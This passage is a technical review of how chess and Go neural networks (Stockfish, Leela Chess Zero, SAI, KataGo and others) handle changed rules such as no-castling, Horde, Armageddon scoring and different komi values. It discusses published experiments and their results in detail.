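The tests on whole games used search. Birchfield reported that in a no-castling event run by Chess.com, Stockfish with its standard evaluation network was only about as strong as Stockfish with the older handwritten evaluation. In ordinary chess, the network was worth about 100 Elo points. Another contributor suspected that such networks mostly contain opening knowledge. Birchfield thought 100 points was too large a gain to come from opening knowledge and blamed the network's structure, which depends heavily on the king's square. Most kings in the training data had castled, so the network would have had much less training on positions with kings on f2 or e1.

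That explanation fits general unfamiliarity better than an outdated preference, though both could occur together. The report is also informal and includes no game counts. The handwritten evaluation may have lost strength too, in which case the network lost more than 100 points in absolute terms.

Leela with search showed no obvious collapse without castling. In *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* (2019), another TalkChess thread, Kai Laskos played two standard Leela networks against each other for 200 games of standard chess and 200 of no-castling chess. Draws fell only from 157 to 153, and White scored about 55% in both. When only White could castle, White won 98 games, drew 95 and lost 7, scoring 73%. Leela evidently coped with lost castling rights in some form. But both players had the same kind of training, so a shared weakness in no-castling chess would have cancelled out.

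### Moving a network to another game

For most chess variants, developers train networks on the variant itself. Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for many chess-like games, uses Stockfish's training code, modified for other boards and pieces. Its developers report that the resulting networks are usually much stronger than the handwritten evaluation. For crazyhouse, where players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, Czech (2019) started training on human crazyhouse games instead of starting from a chess network. These systems show that training on a variant works, but not how much chess weights would help or how badly those weights would play before retraining.

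Part of the difficulty is technical, because AlphaZero-style networks usually have rigid designs built for one game, often with the board as a grid (Rigaux, 2024). Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, used networks that apply the same small filters everywhere on the board, so one network can handle several board sizes. They copied the weights from one game to another by matching inputs and outputs with the same meaning, such as "a square with my piece". If two games differed only in how the software encoded them, the copied network would play both identically. In a game with different rules, it therefore starts with its old strategy.

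The researchers trained a network on each game for 20 hours, using 8 graphics processors. Each transferred network then played 300 games against the one trained on the target game, before and after 20 more hours of training on that game. Both players used 800 search iterations per move, so the results don't measure how the networks play without search, and chess was not among the games.

| Trained on | Moved to | Wins before retraining | Wins after |
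|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 36.7% | 95.0% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36.0% |

In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and in Misère Hex the player who connects them loses. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections. In Gomoku and Connect6, players try to make lines of five and six stones, respectively. Minishogi is Japanese chess on a 5×5 board.

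The old weights sometimes still hurt performance after retraining. A score below 50% at that point means that the transferred network lost to one with half as much total training. Soemers and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures with Diagonal Hex. The connection rules may be too different, or the value network may have learned to predict ties, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

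The minishogi network's opponent on the larger board was weak, so the transfer is less impressive than it looks. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one type of piece, won 52.7% of its games against the same opponent without retraining. Twenty hours of training had evidently not been enough for the opponent to learn shogi properly, and training on the small board was a quicker way to learn the basics.

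*Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, by McEwan and Thielscher, discusses ways to limit this kind of harm. If the layer that outputs move probabilities keeps its weights, the network at first plays as it did in the old game, which helps when good moves in one game tend to be good in the other. McEwan and Thielscher expected resetting the layer to work better for less similar games, because the network would start by exploring at random. Their experiments favoured another approach, in which one network learns from several expert networks before moving to the new game.

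Soemers and colleagues tried resetting the final layers before retraining and saw few major changes. With the reset, the 19×19 Hex network won 0.7% of its Misère Hex games, compared with 3.3% without it, so the harmful habits were apparently not confined to the last layers. The 11×11 Hex network also lost every game of Misère Hex at first, but it was nearly unbeatable after retraining. Losing badly right after a rule change is therefore a poor guide to how much of the old network is worth keeping.

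## Changed winning conditions: Horde and must-win games

Misère Hex reverses the object of the game, and some chess variants also change a player's objective without changing how the pieces move. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

Mészáros and colleagues tested their cloned network on Horde as well as on shuffled boards. Standard chess positions always include both kings, so the network had never trained on a board without a white king, though it can still produce a move for one. Stockfish cannot play Horde because its search aims at checkmate, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 4 as the opponents.

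The network's moves were legal 96.0% of the time, versus 99.9% in standard chess. It came last of the six players, with a relative Elo of −350 compared with −223 for level 0. After 50 games on Lichess, most of them against humans, its rating was 1178 (±68), higher than that of only 8.4% of the site's Horde players. It won 7 of those games, drew 16 and lost 27.

### Which side the network plays better

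Mészáros and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the tournament. They write that the network plays better as Black, which has the new goal, than as White, which has 36 pawns and the usual goal. In the text, they report 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black.

The second number, 76, is a mistake. The results table lists White's wins for every pairing, and the engines playing White beat the network in 205 of 250 games. There were no draws, so the network won 45 games as Black. Its total for both colours is 76 (31 + 45), which matches the reported 15% score over 500 games.

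That leaves 18% as Black and 12% as White, a difference that could be due to chance. Black is also the easier side to play. Black won 613 of 1,000 games when the engines played one another, and the researchers note that Black wins 52% of games on Lichess.

A fairer test is to compare the network's results with those of a player of similar strength against the same opponents. The table shows wins out of 50 games with each colour.

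| Opponent | Network as White | Network as Black | Level 0 as White | Level 0 as Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish level 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Level 2 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 16 |
| Level 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| Total of 200 | 20 | 24 | 11 | 54 |

Level 0 won about five times as often with Black as with White, while playing Black barely helped the network. The network did better than level 0 with the familiar goal and much worse with the new one. If anything, these results suggest the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

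The comparison uses only one engine, Fairy-Stockfish, which is weakened by adding noise to its search, and that noise may hurt White's play more than Black's. The games may also resemble one another, because the network always plays its top choice and Mészáros and colleagues describe varied openings for their other two tournaments but not for Horde.

The network also made illegal moves 5.3% of the time as White and 2.8% as Black. At those rates, it would play 40 moves without an illegal one in only 12% of games as White and 32% as Black. If an illegal move lost the game, illegal moves could account for much of the network's low score and for the difference between the colours.

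### A habit that happens to fit

Even if the network had done well as Black, that alone would not show that it had worked out the new goal. Mészáros and colleagues say that it "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous", but its weights did not change during the tournament, so it learned nothing there. It had already learned to capture in standard chess, where winning material is a means to checkmate. In Horde, capturing is Black's goal, so a player who kept the old habit would often choose the same move as one who had worked out the new goal.

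A program that captures whenever it can, and otherwise moves at random, would be a simple baseline. Having it play the same 250 games as Black would help show how much skill the 45 wins required. If it won about as many, a tendency to capture would be enough to explain the network's wins. The researchers do not report how often the network captured, or how it played when the best move was not a capture.

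Horde positions also have no obvious counterpart in training, because standard chess always has a white king. Adding one to a Horde position would give Black a target and change the best move, so it is hard to say whether any particular mistake in Horde is an outdated move.

### Antichess

In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces or running out of legal moves. Captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece. Most of what a standard network has learned about material is therefore wrong for this game.

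Antichess has the same starting position as standard chess, and the network's input does not state the objective. A search-free policy would therefore open both games the same way, whatever it understands about chess. Later positions would look less familiar, but none would indicate that losing pieces is now good. The interesting question is how much the preferences learned from standard chess would weaken its play.

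Captures are compulsory in antichess, so when exactly one is available, the legal-move filter leaves a single move and the position doesn't test the policy. The informative positions are those with a choice of captures, or with none, where a good antichess player offers pieces and a standard network protects them. As long as both kings remain, many of these positions are also legal in standard chess, so Fairy-Stockfish could score the antichess version and Stockfish the standard one.

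Playing the network against an opponent that picks legal moves at random would clearly separate two explanations of its play. If unfamiliar boards merely made its moves close to random, it should score about 50%. If it still applied its standard preferences, it should score lower, because it would keep trying to save its pieces.

No result seems to exist on how a standard-chess network's move preferences affect its play in antichess. Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, built an AlphaZero-style antichess engine with tree search and a small network of four residual blocks. They trained it through antichess self-play instead of starting from a standard-chess network, so it does not test this.

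The nearest evidence comes from the Hex networks of Soemers and colleagues, although those played with search. Before retraining, the networks trained on 7×7, 9×9, 11×11, 13×13 and 19×19 boards lost every game of Misère Hex, which was played on an 11×11 board. The reversed goal may not explain all of these losses, because the 19×19 network also lost every game of ordinary Hex on that board. The 9×9 network gives clearer evidence that the goal mattered. It coped well with the larger board, winning 56% of its ordinary Hex games against the 11×11 network, but it won no games of Misère Hex.

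The network trained on Misère Hex also lost all its games of ordinary Hex, on every board size. The transferred networks failed even with search. A likely reason is that the search relied on a value network that rated connected positions as good (or, for the network trained on Misère Hex, as bad), so it steered toward the wrong result until it was close enough to the end of the game to find the actual winner.

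### When a draw counts as a loss

Armageddon games, which organisers use to break ties, keep the usual rules of play but change the scoring. White usually gets more time, but Black wins the match if the game is drawn, so White has to win. A player who needs a full point in the last round of an ordinary tournament also has to win.

Must-win games are a particularly clean change for a search-free policy, because every position is also an ordinary chess position and can be compared with itself under the scoring used in training. Suppose White is a rook down but can check the black king forever. Repeating the position is best in ordinary chess, since it saves half a point. In a must-win game it gives up any slim chance White had of winning, so a policy that keeps checking is playing a move that is best only under the ordinary scoring.

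Let W, D and L be the probabilities that a player wins, draws and loses. Leela's value network outputs all three, and the expected result on a scale from −1 to 1 is normally W − L. A draw score d changes this to

Q = W − L + d · D

With d = −1 for White, a draw is as bad as a loss, so Q becomes 2W − 1. Black's draw score is +1. The two moves below, with invented numbers, show how White's ranking of them can reverse.

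| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Q, ordinary scoring | Q, Armageddon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 75% | 5% | +0.15 | −0.60 |
| Sharp | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.00 | −0.40 |

ChessBench's single win percentage rules out this correction. With Leela's value network, a player could make the correction without search by choosing the legal move that leads to the highest W. W would still be a little too low, because the network learned it from games in which neither side had to win, and a player who keeps taking risks should win more often (and lose more often too).

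The best move also depends on the opponent. If chess is a draw with best play, White starts an Armageddon game in a lost position, because a draw counts as a loss for White. Against a perfect opponent, every White move is equally bad, so the loss defined earlier is zero for all of them. One move can be better than another only against a fallible opponent, so any count of outdated moves in these games has to specify the opponent.

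### Leela's draw score

Version 0.24 of Leela Chess Zero added a setting for draw scores (Lc0, 2020). For Armageddon games, the developers recommended −100 for White and 100 for Black, in hundredths. Setting the opponent's draw score to 10 gave slight contempt. They expected little effect on existing networks, since the setting changes Q in the search but not the policy's probabilities.

The Leela Chess Zero team later wrote that the draw score had not worked as well as hoped and had little influence on which openings the engine chose.

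The search formula given at the start shows why the policy can hold things back. Suppose the standard policy gives the safe move a probability of 70% and the sharp move 2%, and consider only these two. With the constant c = 1.5, the exploration terms at equal visit counts differ by about

1.5 × (0.70 − 0.02) × √N / (N/2) ≈ 2.04 / √N

where N is the total number of visits. The sharp move overtakes the safe one when its advantage in Q exceeds this amount, so N has to be greater than (2.04 / advantage)². In the table the advantage is 0.20, and about 100 visits are enough. If the sharp move raised White's winning chances by only one percentage point, the advantage would be 0.02 and the search would need about 10,000 visits.

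Openings are mostly of the second kind, with several sound moves of nearly equal value. The calculation is rough because it treats Q as fixed, when the same policy also directs the search deeper in the tree. But it fits the developers' advice for their later settings, which adjust the win, draw and loss predictions to the players' strength. The developers recommend running at least 10,000 nodes because the policy does not change. A raw policy network uses only the first node, so the draw score has no effect on it.

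### A network trained only on Armageddon

The alternative is to train with the new scoring, so that the policy changes as well. The Leela project did this in test run T71.5, which used only Armageddon games. According to Lc0's published list of networks, the resulting network has 19 blocks of 256 filters and was trained from scratch.

Performance was disappointing because, as Leela Chess Zero explains, White's chances of winning from the starting position are too slim between strong modern engines. Nearly all of AlphaZero's slower self-play games were drawn. AlphaZero was not trying to avoid draws in those games, but if White won no more often in Armageddon, it would lose nearly every game. Almost all the training games would then have the same result, and the value network would have little to learn from in the opening.

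It is unclear how far T71.5 fell short of what such training could achieve. According to Lc0, a self-play run has no natural end and the developers decide when to stop. They published no strength figures for this run with their explanation. The network is public, and comparing its raw policy with that of a standard Leela network on the same openings would show which preferences depend on a draw being worth half a point. Both networks come from self-play with search, but two runs would differ anyway, so the comparison would also need a second standard network to measure that difference.

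For human games, Leela Chess Zero's developers now suggest combining a draw score of −1 with the players' ratings, because weaker players make more mistakes and draw less often, which gives White a real chance to win. In Armageddon, they add 30 to 100 Elo to White's rating advantage to allow for the extra time. They warn that must-win analysis makes little sense for engines or for top grandmasters at slow time controls.

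Another solution is to give White a better starting position. The TalkChess thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* reports tests of a format in which Stockfish rated White about 1.3 pawns ahead at the start and Black won all draws (the Armageddon rule). Leela had no draw score at the time, so one contributor thought it was less useful to test Leela in this format. Fat Fritz, a neural-network engine without a contempt setting, played both sides as if the scoring were normal. White won 177 games, Black won 8 and 185 were drawn, so White scored 47.8% under the Armageddon rule.

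That made the format look balanced, but it doesn't show how much a player loses by not knowing the scoring, because neither player knew it. A match between two copies of the same network, with only one using the draw score, would measure this. The copies should swap colours, since the setting gives White a reason to take risks and Black a reason to avoid them.

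## Go networks trained at a single komi

Black wins a game of Go by finishing ahead on the board by more than the komi, which is usually 7.5 points under Chinese rules, 6.5 under Japanese rules and 0.5 in handicap games. As with must-win chess, changing the komi changes the objective but not the stones or the legal moves, so any position can be tested under both the training komi and a different one.

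DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, on self-play games at 7.5 komi. Volunteers trained Leela Zero, the open-source Go program from which Leela Chess Zero developed, the same way. Both networks receive the current stones, seven earlier boards and the colour of the player to move. They can infer from the colour which side gets the komi, but the input doesn't include its size. They could learn the size only from the results of their training games, where it never varied.

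### A win rate at 7.5

The value network learned from wins and losses, so its output estimates how often a player would win from the position at 7.5 komi against an equal opponent. An output of 95% for White may correspond to a one-point lead in a nearly finished game or a fifteen-point lead in an open one.

The komi can also affect individual moves. According to the Leela Zero FAQ, some self-play games were very short because Black randomly passed at the start and White often passed in reply. Two passes end the game, and White wins an empty board by the komi of 7.5 points. If Black received those points instead, White's pass would lose.

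Lowering komi from 7.5 to 6.5 changes the winner only when Black finishes exactly 7 points ahead before komi. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu et al., 2017) reports that Black won by half a point in only 0.78% of the 6.5-komi games collected from the KGS server. When a game is heading for this margin, a network trained at 7.5 rates every black move near 0%, including the ones that keep the half-point win. Playing White, it rates every move near 100%, so it can choose a safe move that loses by half a point over a riskier move that offers a chance to win.

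Wu and colleagues cite a real case, the program DeepZenGo's loss to Mi Yuting, one of the world's top players, at the World Go Championship. DeepZenGo averaged its value network with rollouts, quick games played from the position to the end. After the loss, one of its developers proposed scoring the rollouts at a komi of 5.5 to offset the network's 7.5, so that the average would behave like 6.5.

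The same researchers measured how much using the wrong komi weakens play. They took 2,630 human games that Black had won by half a point at 6.5 komi and went back ten moves. From there a program played against itself at 6.5 komi, with one side using the network's estimate for 6.5 and the other its estimate for 7.5. The side with the right komi won 51.5% (±1.2) of the games, a small advantage given that the positions were chosen to show the effect. The advantage was probably small because many of the human games contained late mistakes, so they were not really half-point games, and because the program could still find the winning moves through rollouts. AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero do not use rollouts, so they would have to rely on the search reaching the end of the game.

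### Games that look lost from the start

The error is larger at 0.5 komi, where 5.3% of the games that Wu and colleagues collected would have had the opposite result at 7.5 komi. Handicap stones increase the error much more. Wu and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that each stone is worth about 7 points, so White starts a four-stone game roughly 28 points behind. A value network that assumes equal players will then rate almost every white move as losing.

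Older programs without neural networks had the same trouble. In a 2011 article quoted by Althöfer, Petr Baudiš explained that Monte Carlo tree search plays unreasonably in very good or very bad positions because of the "low signal-to-noise ratio". If all moves win about 1% of the time, random variation in the estimates determines which one the program plays.

In *SAI* (2018), Morandin, Amato and colleagues trained copies of Leela Zero on a 7×7 board at 9.5 komi. Fair komi on that board is 9, so Black loses with perfect play. Once a network played almost perfectly as White, its play as Black typically got "randomly worse". The researchers attribute this to the network trying any trick that might still win during training, and they judged these networks only by their games as White.

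Even with the correct komi, a network can overestimate Black's chances in handicap games, because its estimates are for equally strong players and Black is usually the weaker player in these games. When Wu and colleagues gave their network the right komi of 0.5, it estimated Black's chance of winning from the empty board at 63%. Black won only 39.9% of the human games they had collected, because White was often one rank stronger.

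### Why a winning network plays loose moves

Go programs of the AlphaGo family often win by small margins after giving away points in the endgame. SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence), the Go program that Morandin and colleagues built from Leela Zero, models the reason with a curve. Let x be extra points given to the player to move. The chance of winning is then

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

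Here α is the player's expected lead on the board and k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black, so α + k is the expected final margin. The slope β describes how settled the game is. It can reach about 10 near the end of the game, when a single point can decide the result, and is much smaller in the opening.

Suppose β is 0.3 and White leads by 20 points after komi. A solid move keeps the whole lead, and a loose one gives up 5 points.

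| Move | Lead | Win rate | Lead if the komi shifts by 18 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 20 | 99.8% | 2 | 65% |
| Loose | 15 | 98.9% | −3 | 29% |

At the real komi, the two moves' win rates differ by less than one percentage point, so a small prediction error can reverse their ranking. After the shift, they differ by 36 percentage points. The gap grows because the win-rate curve is much steeper in an even position, where one point of score is worth 7.5 percentage points of win rate, than when a player is 20 points ahead, where it is worth only about 0.07.

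This flattening resembles the saturation that keeps chess networks from finishing won games, although in Go the loose player usually still wins. For a player who only wants to win at 7.5 komi, the loose move is barely a mistake, and it may be the better choice if it removes a risk. It becomes a serious mistake when the margin matters, for example when a student wants to learn the best endgame, or when the same position arises at a komi 18 points less favourable, where the loose move turns a probable win into a probable loss.

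The strongest programs avoid the seemingly obvious remedy of training on the score itself. Morandin and colleagues explain that the search averages its evaluations, and a gamble can have a higher average than a safe win. For example, a 10% chance of winning by 100 points and a 90% chance of losing by 5 average out to +5.5, compared with +0.5 for a certain half-point win.

### Feeding Leela Zero a fraction

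The simplest way to adapt Leela Zero to another komi is to change its input, which requires no training. The input marks the side to move with two board-sized planes, each containing only ones or only zeros. In effect, these planes indicate whether that player receives or gives 7.5 points. A user can instead fill them with values between zero and one. If the network interpolates linearly, 0.5 in each plane would mean no komi, and 0.93 for the receiving side would mean about 6.5 points.

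The fraction is not guaranteed to have this effect, since the network was trained only on the two extremes. Informal accounts suggest that smaller Leela Zero networks gave fairly sensible results for values in between, while some later and larger ones gave nonsense. One guess is that larger networks had more freedom to fit the two extremes without behaving smoothly between them.

The other evidence on Leela Zero at unusual komi comes from forums. These are single games and very short matches:

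- A thread on the Online Go Server forum, *Include warning on LeelaZero analysis when not 7.5 komi*, asked the site to warn its users. Its opening post called Leela Zero's analysis of 0.5-komi games invalid and "vastly different" from that of KataGo, which takes the komi as an input.
- Uberdude, in *Experimental LeelaZero*, tried a modified version that could play at zero komi on a famous 19th-century game by Honinbo Shusaku, played before komi existed. It gave Black 60% at the start. For comparison, golem7, in *Komi in the AI age*, reported that Leela gave White about 53.5% at 7.5, so Black's share rose without the komi, as it should.
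- Another contributor to Uberdude's thread posted a handicap game by an account that apparently used a variable-komi version. The moves were so weak that the poster could hardly find one that a 10-kyu amateur, a fairly weak club player, could not have made.
- Vargo, in *Handicap go with LZ variable komi*, had such a version give nine stones to GNU Go, an old program of modest amateur strength. It won 7 games out of 10, and 7 out of 10 again with more search.

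The last two reports can both be true, since Leela Zero may play badly from a position that looks lost and still win if its opponent plays worse. Ten games are also too few to estimate the winning rate precisely, since 7 wins are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### One value for each komi

Wu and colleagues trained a multi-labelled value network that outputs 41 win rates, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. The training data came from 30 million games that a policy network played against itself, each continued until every point on the board had an owner. If Black finished 3 points ahead, the game counted as a win for Black at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above it.

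In one position from a human game that Black ended 3 points ahead on the board, the network gave Black these chances:

| Komi | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's win rate | 68% | 51% | 42% | 42% | 34% |

The figures for 5.5 and 6.5 are almost equal because Black practically never finishes exactly 6 points ahead. The board has 361 points, so when the players own all of them, the difference between their totals is odd. The estimates also give a rough score. They cross 50% between 4.5 and 5.5, so the predicted result is Black finishing 5 points ahead. Over many games, predictions made this way were within 3 points of the result about 20% of the time at the start and 75% near the end.

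A second version of the network also predicted who would own each point on the board. It won 67.6% (±4.1) of 500 games against a program with the plain value network. Those games used the ordinary 7.5 komi, so they don't test play at other values, but the result suggests that learning about the margin improves play at the usual komi. Ownership prediction gave much of the gain even without the komi outputs. A network with ownership alone beat the plain one in either 60.6% or 66.6% of games (the two halves of the published table disagree), and one with the komi outputs alone won 60.4%.

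The komi outputs matter more for dynamic komi, a technique in which the program pretends that the komi is different from the real one. Wu and colleagues look for the komi at which the current position would be close to even, with a win rate between 45% and 55%, and move the pretended komi toward it. The size of the step depends on the stage of the game:

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(8 × (move number / 361 − 0.45)))

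The program covers 97% of the distance at the start, half of it around move 162 and about 5% at move 300. It therefore plays for points in the opening even when it is far ahead or behind, and it returns to the real komi near the end because only the actual winner matters by then.

They tested this by having their program play White against an older version of itself, which received handicap stones. Each figure is the share of 250 games that the newer version won.

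| Handicap | No dynamic komi | Komi set from the network's win rates | Komi set from the rollouts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stone (0.5 komi only) | 74.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% | 38.0% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% | 22.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 4 to 6 percentage points, so the gains at one and two stones could be luck, but those at three and four stones are probably real. Dynamic komi made almost no difference in even games (83.2% against 80.8%).

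The researchers also tried dynamic komi with the plain value network, where only the rollouts could follow the changed komi. The program won 10.4% of its four-stone games, much less than with the 41 outputs. Part of that gap reflects the plain network's general weakness, but the researchers did not report its results without dynamic komi, so the size of that part is unknown.

### Training games that branch

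Morandin and colleagues, who designed SAI, objected to the labels for other komi because the games were played to win at a single komi, and a player who is winning at that komi has no reason to protect the margin. For example, if Black is 20 points ahead on the board but finishes only 9 ahead, Black still wins at a komi of 7.5. The game is then labelled a loss for Black at every komi above 9, though a player who needed the points would have kept them. They add that a single game gives no direct information about the slope of the curve.

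Their network outputs α and β instead of a single win rate, and these two numbers give the whole curve of win rate against komi. To train it to estimate both, they branch the training games. After a game ends, the program picks some of its positions at random and starts a new game from each, adjusting the komi so that the network rates the position as even. If White is 18 points ahead in one of these positions, the komi shifts by 18 points in Black's favor, so both sides have to fight for every point from a position that arose naturally. The researchers report that they could not estimate both numbers accurately without branching. With it, the estimated score in finished or nearly finished 7×7 games was typically within half a point of the true score.

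Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) moved to the 9×9 board in a follow-up with the same short title, *SAI*. Each position had a 2% chance of starting a branch, and a third of the training games were branches. They then matched three of their strongest networks against a weaker one, which they judged to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. All the networks played with 1,000 visits per move.

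| Points taken from the strong network | Wins against the weaker network | Wins against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 22.8% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 64.4% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 16.4% | 2.3% |

With a two-stone handicap and 0.5 komi, only one of the three networks won a game, and it won just one. With the same handicap and 10.5 komi for White, the games were roughly even. No fixed-komi network played under these conditions, so the table does not show how much the curve contributes.

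### Playing for a larger margin

SAI can also aim for a higher score. The search then replaces the win rate at the real komi with the average of the curve over a range of imaginary komi. The range starts at the real komi and, at the full setting, ends at the komi that would make the current position even. In the earlier example, with a slope of 0.3, this average is 88% for the solid move and 72% for the loose one, which widens the gap from 0.9 to 17 percentage points. A more extreme setting always treats the position as even.

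The effect was large when the strong networks played White against the weaker one:

| Setting | Games won | Average margin when winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Average from the real komi to an even position | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
| The same average, but only while ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 points |
| Always as if even | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

The last setting made the networks weaker against opponents of equal strength. Their winning rate against themselves fell from 69.2% to 43.8% as White and from 30.0% to 0.5% as Black. A player who always assumes the game is even takes unnecessary risks when ahead and plays too calmly when behind.

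Against the same weaker opponent, a strong Leela Zero network won all 200 of its games as White, and SAI, set to the average in the second row, won 194. Two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which was which. They put Leela Zero's average margin at 6.3 points and SAI's at 16.0, and they found no loose moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. The two programs had trained differently, so this comparison alone does not prove that the new setting caused the difference. But SAI on its ordinary setting won by 7.5 points on average, close to Leela Zero's figure, so the setting is the most likely cause.

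In 2019 SAI beat Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese 6-dan professional, 3–0 at 7.5 komi. It also played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean 7-dan amateur whose European rating is close to that of some professionals. SAI won the first three, at 7.5 komi and then giving up 2 and 4 points. It lost as White when giving up 6 points, then won by 1.5 points as Black under the same handicap. Five games is a small sample, and Oh missed a winning sequence in the third. SAI played all eight human games on its ordinary setting, and the researchers noticed loose moves at that setting too.

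The third and fourth games against Oh are nearly a controlled test of whether komi affects SAI's choices. SAI played White in both, at 3.5 komi in one and 1.5 in the other, and Oh repeated the same moves, so the games were identical for 15 moves. At move 16 SAI played on different points. Its policy network does not take komi as an input, so it gave the same move probabilities both times. The change must have come from the search, which uses komi through the value curve, or from chance, because SAI ran the search on two threads and may not make the same choice twice. A player using SAI's policy without search would have played the same move in both games.

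## Go networks given komi, board size and rules as inputs

KataGo's policy network receives the komi as an input, so unlike SAI's, it can favour a different move at a different komi even without search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David J. Wu, 2020) describes the design. (This is a different Wu from Wu and colleagues, who built the network with 41 komi outputs.) The network receives as input anything that may change from game to game, and these settings also vary in its training games. A poor move at an unusual komi is therefore the network's own error and not the result of missing input.

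### What the network receives

One part of the input describes each point of the board with 18 yes-or-no entries. They mark whether the point exists on this board, whose stone is there, how many liberties (adjacent empty points) its group has, and where the last five moves were. They also mark moves that the ko rule forbids because they would repeat an earlier position, and a few features that require looking ahead, such as stones that a simple chase would capture.

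The other part has ten numbers for the game as a whole:

- five record which of the last five moves were passes
- one gives the komi
- two give the version of the ko rule
- one states whether a player may capture their own stones
- one combines the komi with the parity of the board size

The network receives the komi divided by 15, with a positive sign when White is to move and a negative sign when Black is. A komi of 7.5 becomes 0.5 for White and −0.5 for Black, and 6.5 becomes about ±0.43. Leela Zero users tried a similar fraction, but their networks had trained only on the two extremes, while KataGo's networks trained on the values in between. A layer converts the ten numbers into adjustments that apply equally to every point on the board, so the komi affects the calculation from the first step.

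Later versions added more rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that training also switched between area scoring, which counts a player's stones and surrounded points, and territory scoring, which counts surrounded points and captures. The network's input specifies which applies. KataGo's *gtp example* configuration file offers Chinese, Japanese, Korean and several other rule sets, and warns that KataGo may not match human rules exactly where they require complex adjudication.

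Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have no input for group tax, an old Chinese rule under which some of a living group's empty points don't count. In the forum thread *AI games under traditional Chinese Weiqi Rules*, Wu, posting as lightvector, pointed out that both networks would evaluate the board as if there were no tax and often lose points.

### One network for many board sizes

Like the networks that Soemers and colleagues moved between games, KataGo uses small filters that can run on a board of any size, but these filters spread information slowly. In KataGo's smallest version, which has six blocks, the ordinary filters carry information at most 14 points in any direction, less than the width of a 19×19 board.

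Global pooling avoids this problem. At two or three places in the network, KataGo takes a group of channels, each holding one number per board point, and calculates each channel's average over the board, its maximum, and the average multiplied by (b − 14)/10, where b is the board width. Another layer turns the results into adjustments and adds them to the other channels at every point. The multiplier is 0.5 on a 19×19 board and −0.5 on a 9×9 board, so the network can learn to treat the same average differently depending on board size.

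Pooling also lets the policy respond to the overall state of the game. Wu notes that strong players choose simple moves when ahead and seek complications when behind. In a two-day training run, removing global pooling lowered playing strength by 176 Elo on the 19×19 board, and the network without it would have needed about 1.6 times as much training to catch up.

### Score and ownership

KataGo's value network predicts the winner, the owner of each point and the probability of each possible final margin. The training games continue until the end, without resignation, so all three have exact labels.

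Wu and colleagues had already found that predicting ownership strengthens play at the usual komi. Wu's explanation is that if a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the ownership label shows which part of the board caused the loss, which the result alone does not. Without the ownership and score outputs, KataGo was 190 Elo points weaker in the same kind of test.

### Varied training games

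Wu's main run produced 4.2 million games, with these variations:

- **Board size.** At first 37.5% of games were on 19×19, rising to 50% after two days. The rest ranged from 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common. At the 50% setting, 9×9 made up only about 0.9% of games. Later runs went down to 7×7.
- **Komi.** It came from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, cut off at three standard deviations and rounded to a whole or half point. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10.
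- **Handicap.** In 5% of games Black could receive extra free moves at the start, up to three on a 19×19 board and none on the two smallest sizes. In 90% of these games the komi rose to compensate White.
- **Rules.** The program switched at random between two versions of the ko rule, and between allowing and forbidding self-capture.
- **Odd openings.** In another 5% of games, the program picked 3 to 10 random moves early on, played the one that the network rated best and adjusted the komi to make the game fair.

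Some of these variations were rare. A komi more than 10 points from 7 came up in only about 1.6% of games, and handicap games without compensation made up 0.5%. Wu thought the variety probably had little effect on strength at ordinary Go. Its purpose was to make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games, in which both players make moves that self-play would never produce.

### Points in decided games

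KataGo's search adds a smaller reward for the score to the usual one for winning, so loose moves cost something even when a player is far ahead. If x is the final margin, the search maximises the expected value of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the board width, x₀ is the margin the network predicts for the current position, and c is 0.5 early in training and 0.4 later. The program resets x₀ before every search, so the curve is always steepest around the expected result.

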